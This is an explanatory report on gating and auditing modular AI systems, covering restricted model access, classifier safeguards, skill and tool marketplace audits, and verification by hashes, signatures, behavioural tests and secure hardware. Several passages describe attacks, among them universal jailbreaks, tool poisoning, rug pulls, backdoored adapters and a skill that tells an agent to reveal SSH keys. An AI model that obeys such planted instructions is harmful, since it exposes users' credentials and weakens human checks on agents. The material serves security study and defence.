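Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity safeguards of this kind, and Anthropic offered it only to selected security and infrastructure organizations, about 50 of them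 according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Anthropic also planned a version for some biomedical researchers that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones.

From the outside, this looks much like switching GRAM's modules on and off for different customers, but the public version contained everything the restricted one did, so its safety depended on the classifiers and the model's own refusals. A public contest that offered rewards for breaking these safeguards ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, which is one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expects that nobody can prevent such jailbreaks entirely, so it also keeps records of all traffic for 30 days to detect attacks.

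A bypass doesn't necessarily release the whole capability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak may unblock only those requests, a narrow one may release a single harmful behaviour, and a universal one releases many. The switch to Opus 4.8 adds some of the protection of a missing module, because clever wording can't get Mythos-level help from a weaker model. This protection applies only to requests that the classifiers catch.

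OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the widely available version reviews and patches code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program that proves a vulnerability can be exploited. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorized activity.

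A small group of testers got Astra's full cybersecurity abilities first. Fortune (2026) reported that the group includes the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organizations. Other defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, one of two access tiers that OpenAI describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*. This tier offers approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for authorized defensive work.

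These safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask. Many cyber defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of an earlier model. Withholding a cybersecurity module from most customers would not solve this problem, because unverified defenders would get a model that was worse at their work instead of one that refused their requests.

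### When the company can't tell who is asking

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

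Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic could easily have blocked particular accounts on its servers, but it didn't know which ones to block.

An identity check at sign-up would have solved only part of this. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies build models into internal tools and software agents, which send requests automatically. One business account may serve employees of a dozen nationalities, and the developer sees only the account. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the country. To comply, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check their staff's nationalities and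 send the result with every request. The firm calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

A removable module might not have prevented the dispute. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, Fable 5 would probably have written the code even without a module for advanced hacking, because ordinary programming ability was enough. The order also named whole models, so Anthropic could not have complied by switching off one capability.

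Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The first customers to regain access came from the restricted programme, whose members Anthropic had chosen in advance.

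### Apple's rules for adapters on its devices

Apple put its permission check at a different point, before an app's release. Its devices with version 26 of their operating systems have a built-in language model, and app makers could train LoRA adapters for it. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* explains that anyone in its developer programme who accepted the terms could download the training tools and test an adapter locally. To put an adapter in a released app, the developer had to ask Apple for a permission called an entitlement.

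The entitlement controls which developers may distribute adapters, not which users get them. An adapter takes about 160 megabytes, and Apple recommends that apps download it from a server. A developer who wanted to keep an adapter from some customers would have to check their accounts on that server before sending the file.

Each adapter also works with only one version of the built-in model, so Apple tells developers to train a separate adapter for each version they support. Developers report that the system compares a signature in the adapter file with the installed model and won't load an adapter that doesn't match. This prevents the kind of mismatch that Aharon and colleagues found among public adapters.

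By 2026 Apple had gone beyond the version rule and was withdrawing support for custom adapters altogether. According to Apple's page, toolkit version 26.0.0 is the last and doesn't work with version 27 of its operating systems. In a developer forum thread, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a reply that appears to come from Apple staff confirms that the company no longer supports adapters from version 27 on. Another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, calls the toolkit deprecated and refers developers to a newer framework, Core AI. Apple can retire every custom adapter at once because it controls the base model they all need. Developers whose apps rely on an adapter have to replace it before their users update.

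### Publishing a model without its sensitive module

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't check anyone's permission afterwards. People who download the model can remove its refusals, run it without a classifier and switch on any module in the file. To withhold a virology module, the developer therefore has to delete the module's weights from the published copy, because users could reverse a switch set to 0.

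Roland and colleagues describe the usual choice between a model's benefits and its risks of misuse as all-or-nothing. A developer could instead publish the general model with a module deleted and offer the full model to vetted laboratories through her own servers. AE Studio (2026), which led the work on GRAM and so has an interest in its success, promotes this use. In its press release, chief executive Judd Rosenblatt claims that the released model behaved as if it had never learned the removed information, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. The experiments support a narrower claim, because they used research models and simulated attackers with very little training text, while a determined group with a published model could use far more.

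The deleted module also has to stay secret. The virology module in GRAM's main experiment would take up only about 98 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If a laboratory received that file and someone leaked it, anyone could reattach it to the published model. The developer couldn't prevent this by updating the base model, as Apple can, because people would still have copies of the old version. It would be safer to let laboratories use the full model on the developer's servers without sending them the file.

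Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a ban on open-weight models in a post that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also considers open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones, because developers can't easily monitor their use or add guardrails, and can't withdraw the weights after release. He proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He mentions modular training as one method that may make open models safer, and says that testing should determine whether it does.

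### Recalling a module after release

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours because customers never had its weights. A website that lets people download files has much less control. One example is Civitai, where people share models and adapters for generating images. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models made to depict real people. Many of these were LoRA adapters trained on photographs of one person, and some users had made sexual images with them.

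Civitai's ban removed the adapters from its own site, but users had organized to save copies. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The people depicted then had to ask a second company to remove the models. An image adapter is easy to copy and works for anyone who has the right base model, which in most cases was also free to download.

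The ban probably still had some effect, because casual users no longer found the adapters when they searched Civitai, and some of the adapters may have disappeared for good. But a recall that depends on every host's cooperation can't guarantee that nobody has the module, so a developer who needs that guarantee shouldn't release the file.

### Does vetting favour large companies?

Critics object that restricted access lets a few companies decide who may use important technology. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that closed models weaken competition and create single points of failure, while open ones let many more people find flaws and build safeguards. The restricted programmes lend some support to these objections. Large, established organizations can most easily prove that they are trustworthy, and a firm that OpenAI rejects can't compare itself with approved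 firms that it won't name. Fortune reports that OpenAI also regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore has a commercial interest in the market whose members it vets.

Governments can distort competition too. Cody complains that the June order cut American defenders off from one of their best tools but left OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had broadly similar abilities, on sale. Computer Weekly reports that more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter urging the government to lift the order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government soon afterwards asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

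Vetting can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Wybitul admits that a biosafety certificate may not exist in every country and suggests developers work with regional authorities and approve some researchers by hand in the meantime. Wybitul's main reply is that vetting can leave every legitimate user at least as well off as before, if a company asks for credentials only when it would otherwise refuse to answer. A user can then accept the refusal, as she does today, or prove who she is and get an answer.

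That reply is sound about the user's own access, but it leaves out her competitors. A small security firm that gets refusals may lose contracts to a rival with Mythos 5, and would have been better off if neither had it. The reply also doesn't cover questions that models now answer freely. To stop attackers from splitting up harmful requests, a developer would have to require a check for some of those questions too, and Wybitul concedes that this would cause legitimate users delay and inconvenience.

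Amodei answers the charge of protectionism by saying he opposes the bans that would shield American AI companies from open competitors. He also doubts the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. If he is right about biology, the case for vetting is much stronger there than in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and patch a flaw.

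Modules could make it easier to approve small applicants, because a laboratory that studies one family of viruses wouldn't need access to a model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's planned biology programme aims for the same kind of separation by lifting only some safeguards. But someone still has to examine each application, and a university department with no compliance staff will find the process harder than a large drug company will.

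## How do tools, document stores and skill files compare with trained modules?

A company can also add abilities to a model without training any weights. It can connect a tool, a program the model can call. It can connect a document store, which software searches for passages relevant to a request. Or it can install a skill file, which holds written instructions and sometimes code. All three work even with a model the company rents and can't modify.

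### How a request uses each one

Suppose a clerk at the insurance company tells the model that the customer with policy 4417 has a burst pipe and a $1,900 repair bill, and asks how much to pay.

**With a tool,** the model's prompt already contains a description of a program that looks up policies. The model writes a call that names the program and gives the number 4417. The company's software runs the program and adds the result to the prompt: the policy covers water damage, but the customer pays the first $250. The model answers $1,650. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) explains that an MCP server offers the tools, while software on the user's side passes their descriptions to the model and carries out the calls it selects.

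**With a document store,** software searches the company's claims manual before the model answers. One method tested in *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) splits documents into blocks, finds the block most similar to the prompt and places it before the prompt. Here the block might be a paragraph ruling out payment for leaks that the customer ignored for two weeks. With that paragraph in its input, the model responds with a question for the clerk about when the leak began.

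**With a skill file,** the company writes its procedure in SKILL.md and puts it in a folder with any scripts the procedure needs. Anthropic explains that an agent, a model working through a task in steps, loads only each skill's name and description at startup. If the clerk's question matches the description, the model opens the full instructions. Following them, it might check the date of the leak, run a script that subtracts the customer's share, and send any payment above $5,000 to a supervisor.

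### Reading, withholding and deleting them

An auditor can read the manual and the skill file directly, which she can't do with an adapter. She can read a tool's code too, if the company has it. When another firm runs the tool, she sees only its description and outputs.

Ordinary permissions control access to tools, document stores and skill files. Tools are the easiest to withhold, because a tool can stay on the operator's server and check the user's account at every call. A document search has to skip files the user isn't allowed to open, or the model could quote them. Skills are files that a team can keep in Google Drive or the version-control system Git, as Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* points out, so existing permissions cover them. But the model reads a skill as part of its prompt, so an authorized user may be able to make the model repeat the text.

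Deleting any of these files removes everything in it and leaves no weights to restore. As with an adapter, the base model keeps whatever it had already learned, so it can still subtract $250 from $1,900 without the skill file. Some tools provide abilities that no weights could store, such as reading today's policy records or paying a claim. Disconnecting the only tool that pays claims therefore removes the system's ability to pay them.

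### What audits of public marketplaces found

People often install skills that strangers wrote. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,132 skills they collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. Fixed rules and automated filters picked out suspicious skills, and a language model then judged each one. The method found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills. On 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.

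Liu and colleagues define a vulnerability broadly, to include both password theft and careless habits such as not specifying a software library's version. They found patterns that strongly suggest malice in 5.2% of skills.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counted only skills that two researchers agreed were malicious, and found far fewer. Automated screening reduced 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates, which the researchers ran in a test environment. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and the researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. That is probably an underestimate, since the screening could have missed some malicious skills and others may have stayed dormant during the test.

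The largest audit, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), suggests that most alarms from marketplace scanners are false. It draws on 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub. Scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

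Holzbauer and colleagues then checked 2,887 flagged cases against the software projects that contained them, since a skill that reads passwords, for example, looks less alarming inside a well-documented password manager. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. But a language model made this judgment from short extracts of at most three code files per project and 100 lines per file. An attacker could put a malicious skill in a plausible project and hide the harmful part outside those extracts.

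Scanners also miss many bad skills. *After the Party* (2026) compared scanners on skills for the OpenClaw agent and found that they caught between 22% and 61% of those they should have flagged. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found that NVIDIA's SkillSpector advised against installing up to 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. Users will soon learn to ignore a warning that appears so often.

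Tools have had less scrutiny. *Same Name, Different Server* cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found general security flaws in 7.2%. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 5.5% for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model.

### Plain language and later changes

Many scanners look for dangerous code, but many skills contain no code. In March 2026, 44.3% of ClawHub's 48,682 skills included executable code, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), and the rest were written entirely in ordinary language. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skill that tells the agent to summarize the user's SSH keys (login credentials) in its answer, which could expose the keys without any suspicious code. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) found that two scanners, run offline,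 missed most instructions that loosen human checks on an agent.

The same sentence can also have different effects on different models. When Swadha and colleagues gave models written instructions for calculating fees, a 4-billion-parameter model scored at most 0.531, while Claude Haiku scored 0.958 with the same kind of instructions. A harmful procedure that fails on a small model could therefore start to work after an upgrade. Scanners can't detect this because, as *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) notes, they never run the skill. They also can't show whether the agent will choose the skill at the right time or whether another skill will interfere with it.

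Other threats arrive after a skill has been scanned. Liu and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a skill for making animated images could download and run ransomware. The user approved the skill once, and that approval covered everything it downloaded later.

The skill itself may change too. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects. An attacker could have re-registered the old account names and supplied new files under the same listings. A tool on someone else's server can change without a new download. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes an attack called a rug pull, in which a server changes what a tool does after the user has approved it.

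Changes to skills are common, though most are harmless. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that 64.3% of the GitHub skills it collected had at least two saved versions. A company can keep its own copy of the version it approved and block downloads while the skill runs. These steps don't protect the company against changes to a tool on another company's server.

### Can a store replace knowledge in the weights?

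Most document stores only supplement what a model learned in training. SILO was an early attempt to keep a whole class of text out of the weights. Min and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain text and permissively licensed software. They put legally riskier material, such as copyrighted books and private emails, in a store that the model used only at run time. Deleting a text from the store guarantees that it contributes to no later prediction.

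The more successful version of SILO looks up individual tokens. It searches the store for contexts like the current one, notes which token came next in each, and combines the result with the model's own prediction:

P(next token) = λ × P(model) + (1 − λ) × P(store)

If λ is 0.6, and the model gives a word a probability of 0.2 while the store gives it 0.7, the combined probability is 0.40.

Min and colleagues measured the loss in performance using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Across eight collections of text, SILO averaged 19.0 without the store and 12.0 with it. Pythia, an ordinary model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text, averaged 11.3. Placing whole passages in the prompt lowered SILO's perplexity only to 16.9.

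The results behind this average vary widely. With its store, SILO predicted news better than Pythia did (8.0 against 12.0) but did worse on a collection of mostly copyrighted books (17.4 against 12.6). Each test also used a store of the same kind of text as the test, which a general-purpose product might not have.

SILO's weights still learn facts from the text they train on. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by marking the facts in Wikipedia and moving them to a database of 54.6 million entries. When a training text gives Napoleon's birthplace, for example, the model learns to request it from the database but isn't trained to predict the answer. To make the model forget the birthplace, an operator deletes the entry.

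Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether deleting a fact from a model's database stops the model from giving it as an answer. They ran 12,228 tests, each on a fact they had deleted under all its known names. With the database disconnected, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of tests, so very few of the facts were in the weights. With the database connected, it gave the answer in 0.7% of tests on the original database and 13.6% on versions with many near-duplicates. Before the deletions, the model had answered only about a third of the questions on those versions correctly, so deletion removed little more than half of its accuracy. An operator might, for example, delete the entry for the capital of the United States but leave a near-duplicate that gives the government's seat as Washington, D.C.

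*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from simple database entries to short pieces of text. The table compares its 360-million-parameter model with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text.

| Test (score in %) | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM with its store | Co-LMLM without its store |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
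| Less famous subjects (PopQA) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

With the store, the model beat the ordinary one on every test, and it did about as well on general language tasks. Without the store, it did worse, most clearly on TriviaQA and T-REx. The 33.3% on T-REx doesn't necessarily mean that a third of the facts stayed in the weights, because a model can guess some answers. For example, one T-REx item asks it to complete a sentence that calls a man "an Indian" something, and the answer is "actor".

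This approach also requires pretraining a new model on text in which software has marked every fact. The largest store in the experiments held 2.2 billion entries. On PopQA, most of the model's errors came from retrieving the wrong entry. Nobody has shown that the method works at the size of a commercial model. It also applies only to knowledge that fits in short entries, so it couldn't remove an ability such as planning an experiment.

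### One procedure as a skill file and as an adapter

Suppose the insurance company holds its water-damage procedure both as the skill file and as an adapter trained on 2,000 past claims. Swadha and colleagues' tests suggest that the two could work equally well if the procedure consists mostly of rules. On three rule-like tasks, instructions written from 400 examples matched an adapter trained on 2,000. The adapter did better at calculating fees, raising the small model's score to 0.698, and at calling tools, where it scored 0.895 and no written skill exceeded 0.40.

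Now suppose that a dishonest employee has added a rule to both: approve any bill from one particular repair firm without asking for photographs.

The auditor can find that sentence by reading the skill file. She should also read the scripts, check what they download, and run the skill on the model the clerks use. She can compare the model's answers with and without the adapter, but she might never try a bill from that firm. Swadha and colleagues recovered less than half of the instructions from adapters even in favourable conditions, so she couldn't count on recovering this one. One advantage of the adapter for her is that it can't download new instructions after she has approved it.

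The administrator can restrict either the skill file or the adapter to the claims department by checking accounts before loading it. The skill file is easier to leak, because a clerk can copy its text or ask the model to recite it. The adapter may be harder to withhold completely if other departments have similar ones. In *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026), agents kept much of their ability when they loaded the adapter for a different skill, while the text for a different skill gave them little useful guidance.

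She will also want to know which claims the dishonest rule affected. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the event records of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, include the name of the skill that ran but not its version. Unless the company records versions itself, she may have to recheck every water-damage claim. She would have the same problem with the adapter if the server logs only its name.

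A user can remove the procedure from his own laptop by deleting the skill's folder and any saved conversations that quote its instructions, then starting a new session. He can delete the adapter as easily if it is a separate file, but if the company merged it into the base model, he needs an unmerged copy of that model. He can't delete either one on the company's server and has to ask the administrator. If the company trained the adapter to replace the skill file, the adapter would still apply the dishonest rule after the file was deleted.

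## How can an outsider confirm which modules a system contains?

When an auditor approves the insurance company's adapter, she approves one file. Customers use a server she can't inspect, and the company could load a different adapter there the next day, by mistake or on purpose. Anyone relying on her report needs evidence that it applies to the system they are using.

A developer might make four separate claims about such a system:

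- This file is the one the auditor examined.
- The system is running that file.
- The system doesn't contain a particular module.
- The system doesn't have a particular capability.

An outsider can check a file by comparing it with the auditor's record. But a company can keep the approved adapter on its disk and run another one, so she needs evidence from the running system to check what is running. The company can also run the approved adapter together with a second, undeclared one. To rule out a module, she therefore needs a complete account of everything the system can load. A system without a virology module can still have a base model that learned virology from ordinary text, so ruling out a capability requires testing what the system can do.

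### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is 35 megabytes or 350 gigabytes. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the auditor puts the hash in her report, anyone who has the file can recalculate it and see whether it matches. The check takes very little computation, even for very large models.

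A developer can safely publish a hash of a module's weights because it reveals nothing useful about them. The hash also gives no information about behaviour, so an adapter with a backdoor has as valid a hash as a clean one. Two files can describe the same LoRA adapter with different pairs of matrices B and A. Their hashes are then unrelated, although the model behaves identically with either file.

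A digital signature adds evidence of who vouches for the file. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced free signing software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, that works with models of any format or size. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the software hashes every file and writes a manifest listing each file's path and hash. The developer then signs the manifest, using either their own keys or a service called Sigstore.

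Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the second option. Sigstore issues a certificate that identifies the developer and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, where the company can spot a model that an insider has signed in its name. OpenSSF (2025) published a written specification in June, after the software was released, and thanked contributors at companies including Google, NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft. The software was still at an early stage in October, when Sigstore released *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) with the label "alpha".

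A list of files is not enough for a modular system, because an operator can build different systems from the same files. When Aharon and colleagues halved the strength of four merged adapters, the model regained most of its lost mathematics score, yet no adapter file had changed. A developer can record such choices in a settings file and include that file in the signed manifest. For the hospital's model, the full record might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

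| Entry | Value | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Version 3.1, 16-bit weights | 7c1e…40 |
| Adapter merged first | Virology, rank 16, s = 2 | a90b…d7 |
| Adapter merged second | Coding, rank 8, s = 1 | 03f8…6c |
| Merging method | Plain addition, rounded to 16 bits after each adapter | |
| Adapters loaded on request | None | |
| Tools | Drug database, version 12 | 5be2…91 |
| Merged weights | One file | e4d2…1f |

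The order in which modules are merged can change the result because computers round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and adds 0.3 and −0.4 to a weight of 9.8. If it adds 0.3 first, it gets 10.1, rounds that to 10 and ends with 9.6. If it adds −0.4 first, it gets 9.4 and ends with 9.7. The difference would rarely affect the system's answers, but it changes the hash of the merged file.

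An auditor who has all the files can repeat the merge and compare her result with the last row. A match confirms that the merged weights contain those two adapters and nothing else on top of the base model, but the results will match only if her software rounds in exactly the same way.

In a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs stored model files but not the models' outputs. According to the draft, no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version.

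### Testing which model an interface serves

An outsider who can only send prompts can compare the system's answers with those of the model she expects. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The test requires reference answers, which she can get by running the published weights if the model is open, or by using answers she collected earlier, for instance during the audit, if it is closed.

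The test sends the same prompts to both systems and counts how many positions in two answers have the same token. It then calculates

score = (average matches within the reference answers) + (average matches within the new answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

If two answers from the same set share 12 tokens on average, and answers from different sets share 9, the score is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the same model wrote both sets, the score should be close to 0. To learn how high the score can get by chance, the researchers repeatedly draw two sets of answers from the reference model and score them against each other.

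Gao and colleagues tried this on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for rounded weights or hidden watermarks. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. One of these fine-tunes was on computer code, and the test detected it from continuations of Wikipedia passages. Prompts on one subject might therefore reveal an undeclared module for another, though the researchers tested full fine-tunes, not adapters.

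In tests of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. The answers from Perplexity's version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 differed from the original's about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

A dishonest provider can make the test much weaker. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter model with answers from a version rounded to 8 bits. When the rounded version supplied only 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it detected rounding less than 20% of the time even without mixing, which is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' results. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send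 only those to the genuine model.

Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to its tokens works better. But Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and software, and the tester needs the reference model's weights to calculate the probabilities for comparison. Many providers also reveal few or none of their models' token probabilities.

By 2026 it had become very cheap to test whether a service had substituted one whole model for another. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model chooses from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the tester asks each of five questions 50 times and compares the frequencies with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. The researchers used 16 current models,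 including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and substituted each for every other. For the four models they examined most closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time cost of at most 96 cents for the reference answers.

Miao and colleagues warn that their test checks behaviour and can't verify weights. A service running the advertised model can fail because its system prompt changed, and a failure doesn't show whether the model was substituted or a tool or document search was added. A pass is also limited evidence of which modules a system contains. Asking for a colour or number 250 times is unlikely to trigger a backdoor, and since servers can select modules for each request, an auditor may not get the same ones as another customer.

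These tests still help catch ordinary fraud. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. At three such services, 11 of 24 model endpoints failed a fingerprint test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers add that an endpoint that passes once may switch models later, so a customer would have to keep testing.

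### Why developers keep weights private

An outsider could check much more if developers handed over their weights, but developers have good reasons not to. Weights are expensive to train, and a competitor who obtained them would get the benefit for free. A developer can't recall leaked weights, and an adapter may hold private data, such as the insurance company's claims. And a buyer who receives a small developer's adapter for inspection no longer needs to pay for it.

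Auditors have secrets too. If the developer sees the test questions in advance, it can train the model to pass them.

Outsiders can check which modules a system contains by repeating a merge or comparing token probabilities with a reference model, but both methods expose the weights. Publishing a hash or answering test prompts keeps the weights private. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware do too, and they can give stronger evidence than test prompts.

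### Zero-knowledge proofs for adapters

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Roy, Potash and Villagra (2025), in *ZKLoRA*, apply this to a private adapter. Suppose a laboratory offers the hospital a virology adapter but won't send the file until the hospital pays. They could proceed as follows:

1. The hospital runs the base model on its own computers. At each matrix that the adapter modifies, it sends the input vector x to the laboratory.
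2. The laboratory calculates BAx and returns the result, which the hospital adds to the base model's output.
3. Afterwards, the laboratory produces a proof for each pair of matrices that it calculated the returned numbers correctly from its private A and B.
4. The hospital checks the proofs and rejects the adapter if any of them fails.

Checking takes one or two seconds per pair. The largest test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 80 adapted matrices, so the hospital could check them all in less than three minutes. Setup and proof took about 102 seconds per pair on average for three inputs of only five tokens each, so the laboratory would need over two hours for all 80 if it handled them one after another.

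The proof shows only that the laboratory did the adapter's arithmetic correctly. A useless or harmful adapter could still pass, so the hospital still has to judge the answers. The proof also does not cover the base model's calculations, and Roy and colleagues list adding them as the next step. They presented the work as a workshop poster at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025, and it is best regarded as a prototype.

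The similarly named *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a developer prove that they carried out a step of LoRA training correctly on certain data, while keeping the data and weights private. In tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters, checking a proof took less than four seconds. For the slowest model, producing the proof and the cryptographic commitments it relies on (sealed records of the numbers involved) took about 13 minutes for one training step on one example. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take more than nine days. The paper later appeared at the 2026 NDSS security conference under the name *VeriLoRA*.

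*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) extends the idea to a whole training history. Its proof is meant to show that a released model came from a public starting model, by a declared training procedure, on a dataset the developer has committed to. This could help rule out hidden modules, because the proof would fail if an undeclared adapter had been merged during training.

To prove which model wrote an answer, a developer has to cover every layer, not only the adapter. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which proving one prediction by a 68-million-parameter image model took 41 minutes. According to Liao and colleagues, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reduced the proving time to under 25 seconds for a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, and another system, zkLLM, handled a model with 13 billion parameters. But a commercial service generates thousands of tokens a second, so a delay of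 even a few seconds per proof would be impractical for most of its traffic. A developer could instead prove a random sample of answers, if the customers choose the sample after receiving the answers.

### Audits inside attested hardware

Secure hardware avoids most of this extra calculation but requires everyone to trust its manufacturer. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip also measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract. The signed measurement is called an attestation.

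*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to let a developer and an auditor work together without trusting each other. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key, and both sides check the attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test without revealing the weights to the auditor or the questions to the developer. It releases a single overall result and a signed record of the hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions. This record goes into a public log.

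A customer can later use the model inside another enclave, which will not start if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. This record is much stronger evidence than a statistical test because it identifies the weights that produced that answer.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's cloud service. Its enclaves could not use graphics processors (GPUs), so it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with ordinary processors outside an enclave. The researchers also rounded the model's weights to 4 bits to save memory. The rounded version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with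 58.9% for the unrounded version.

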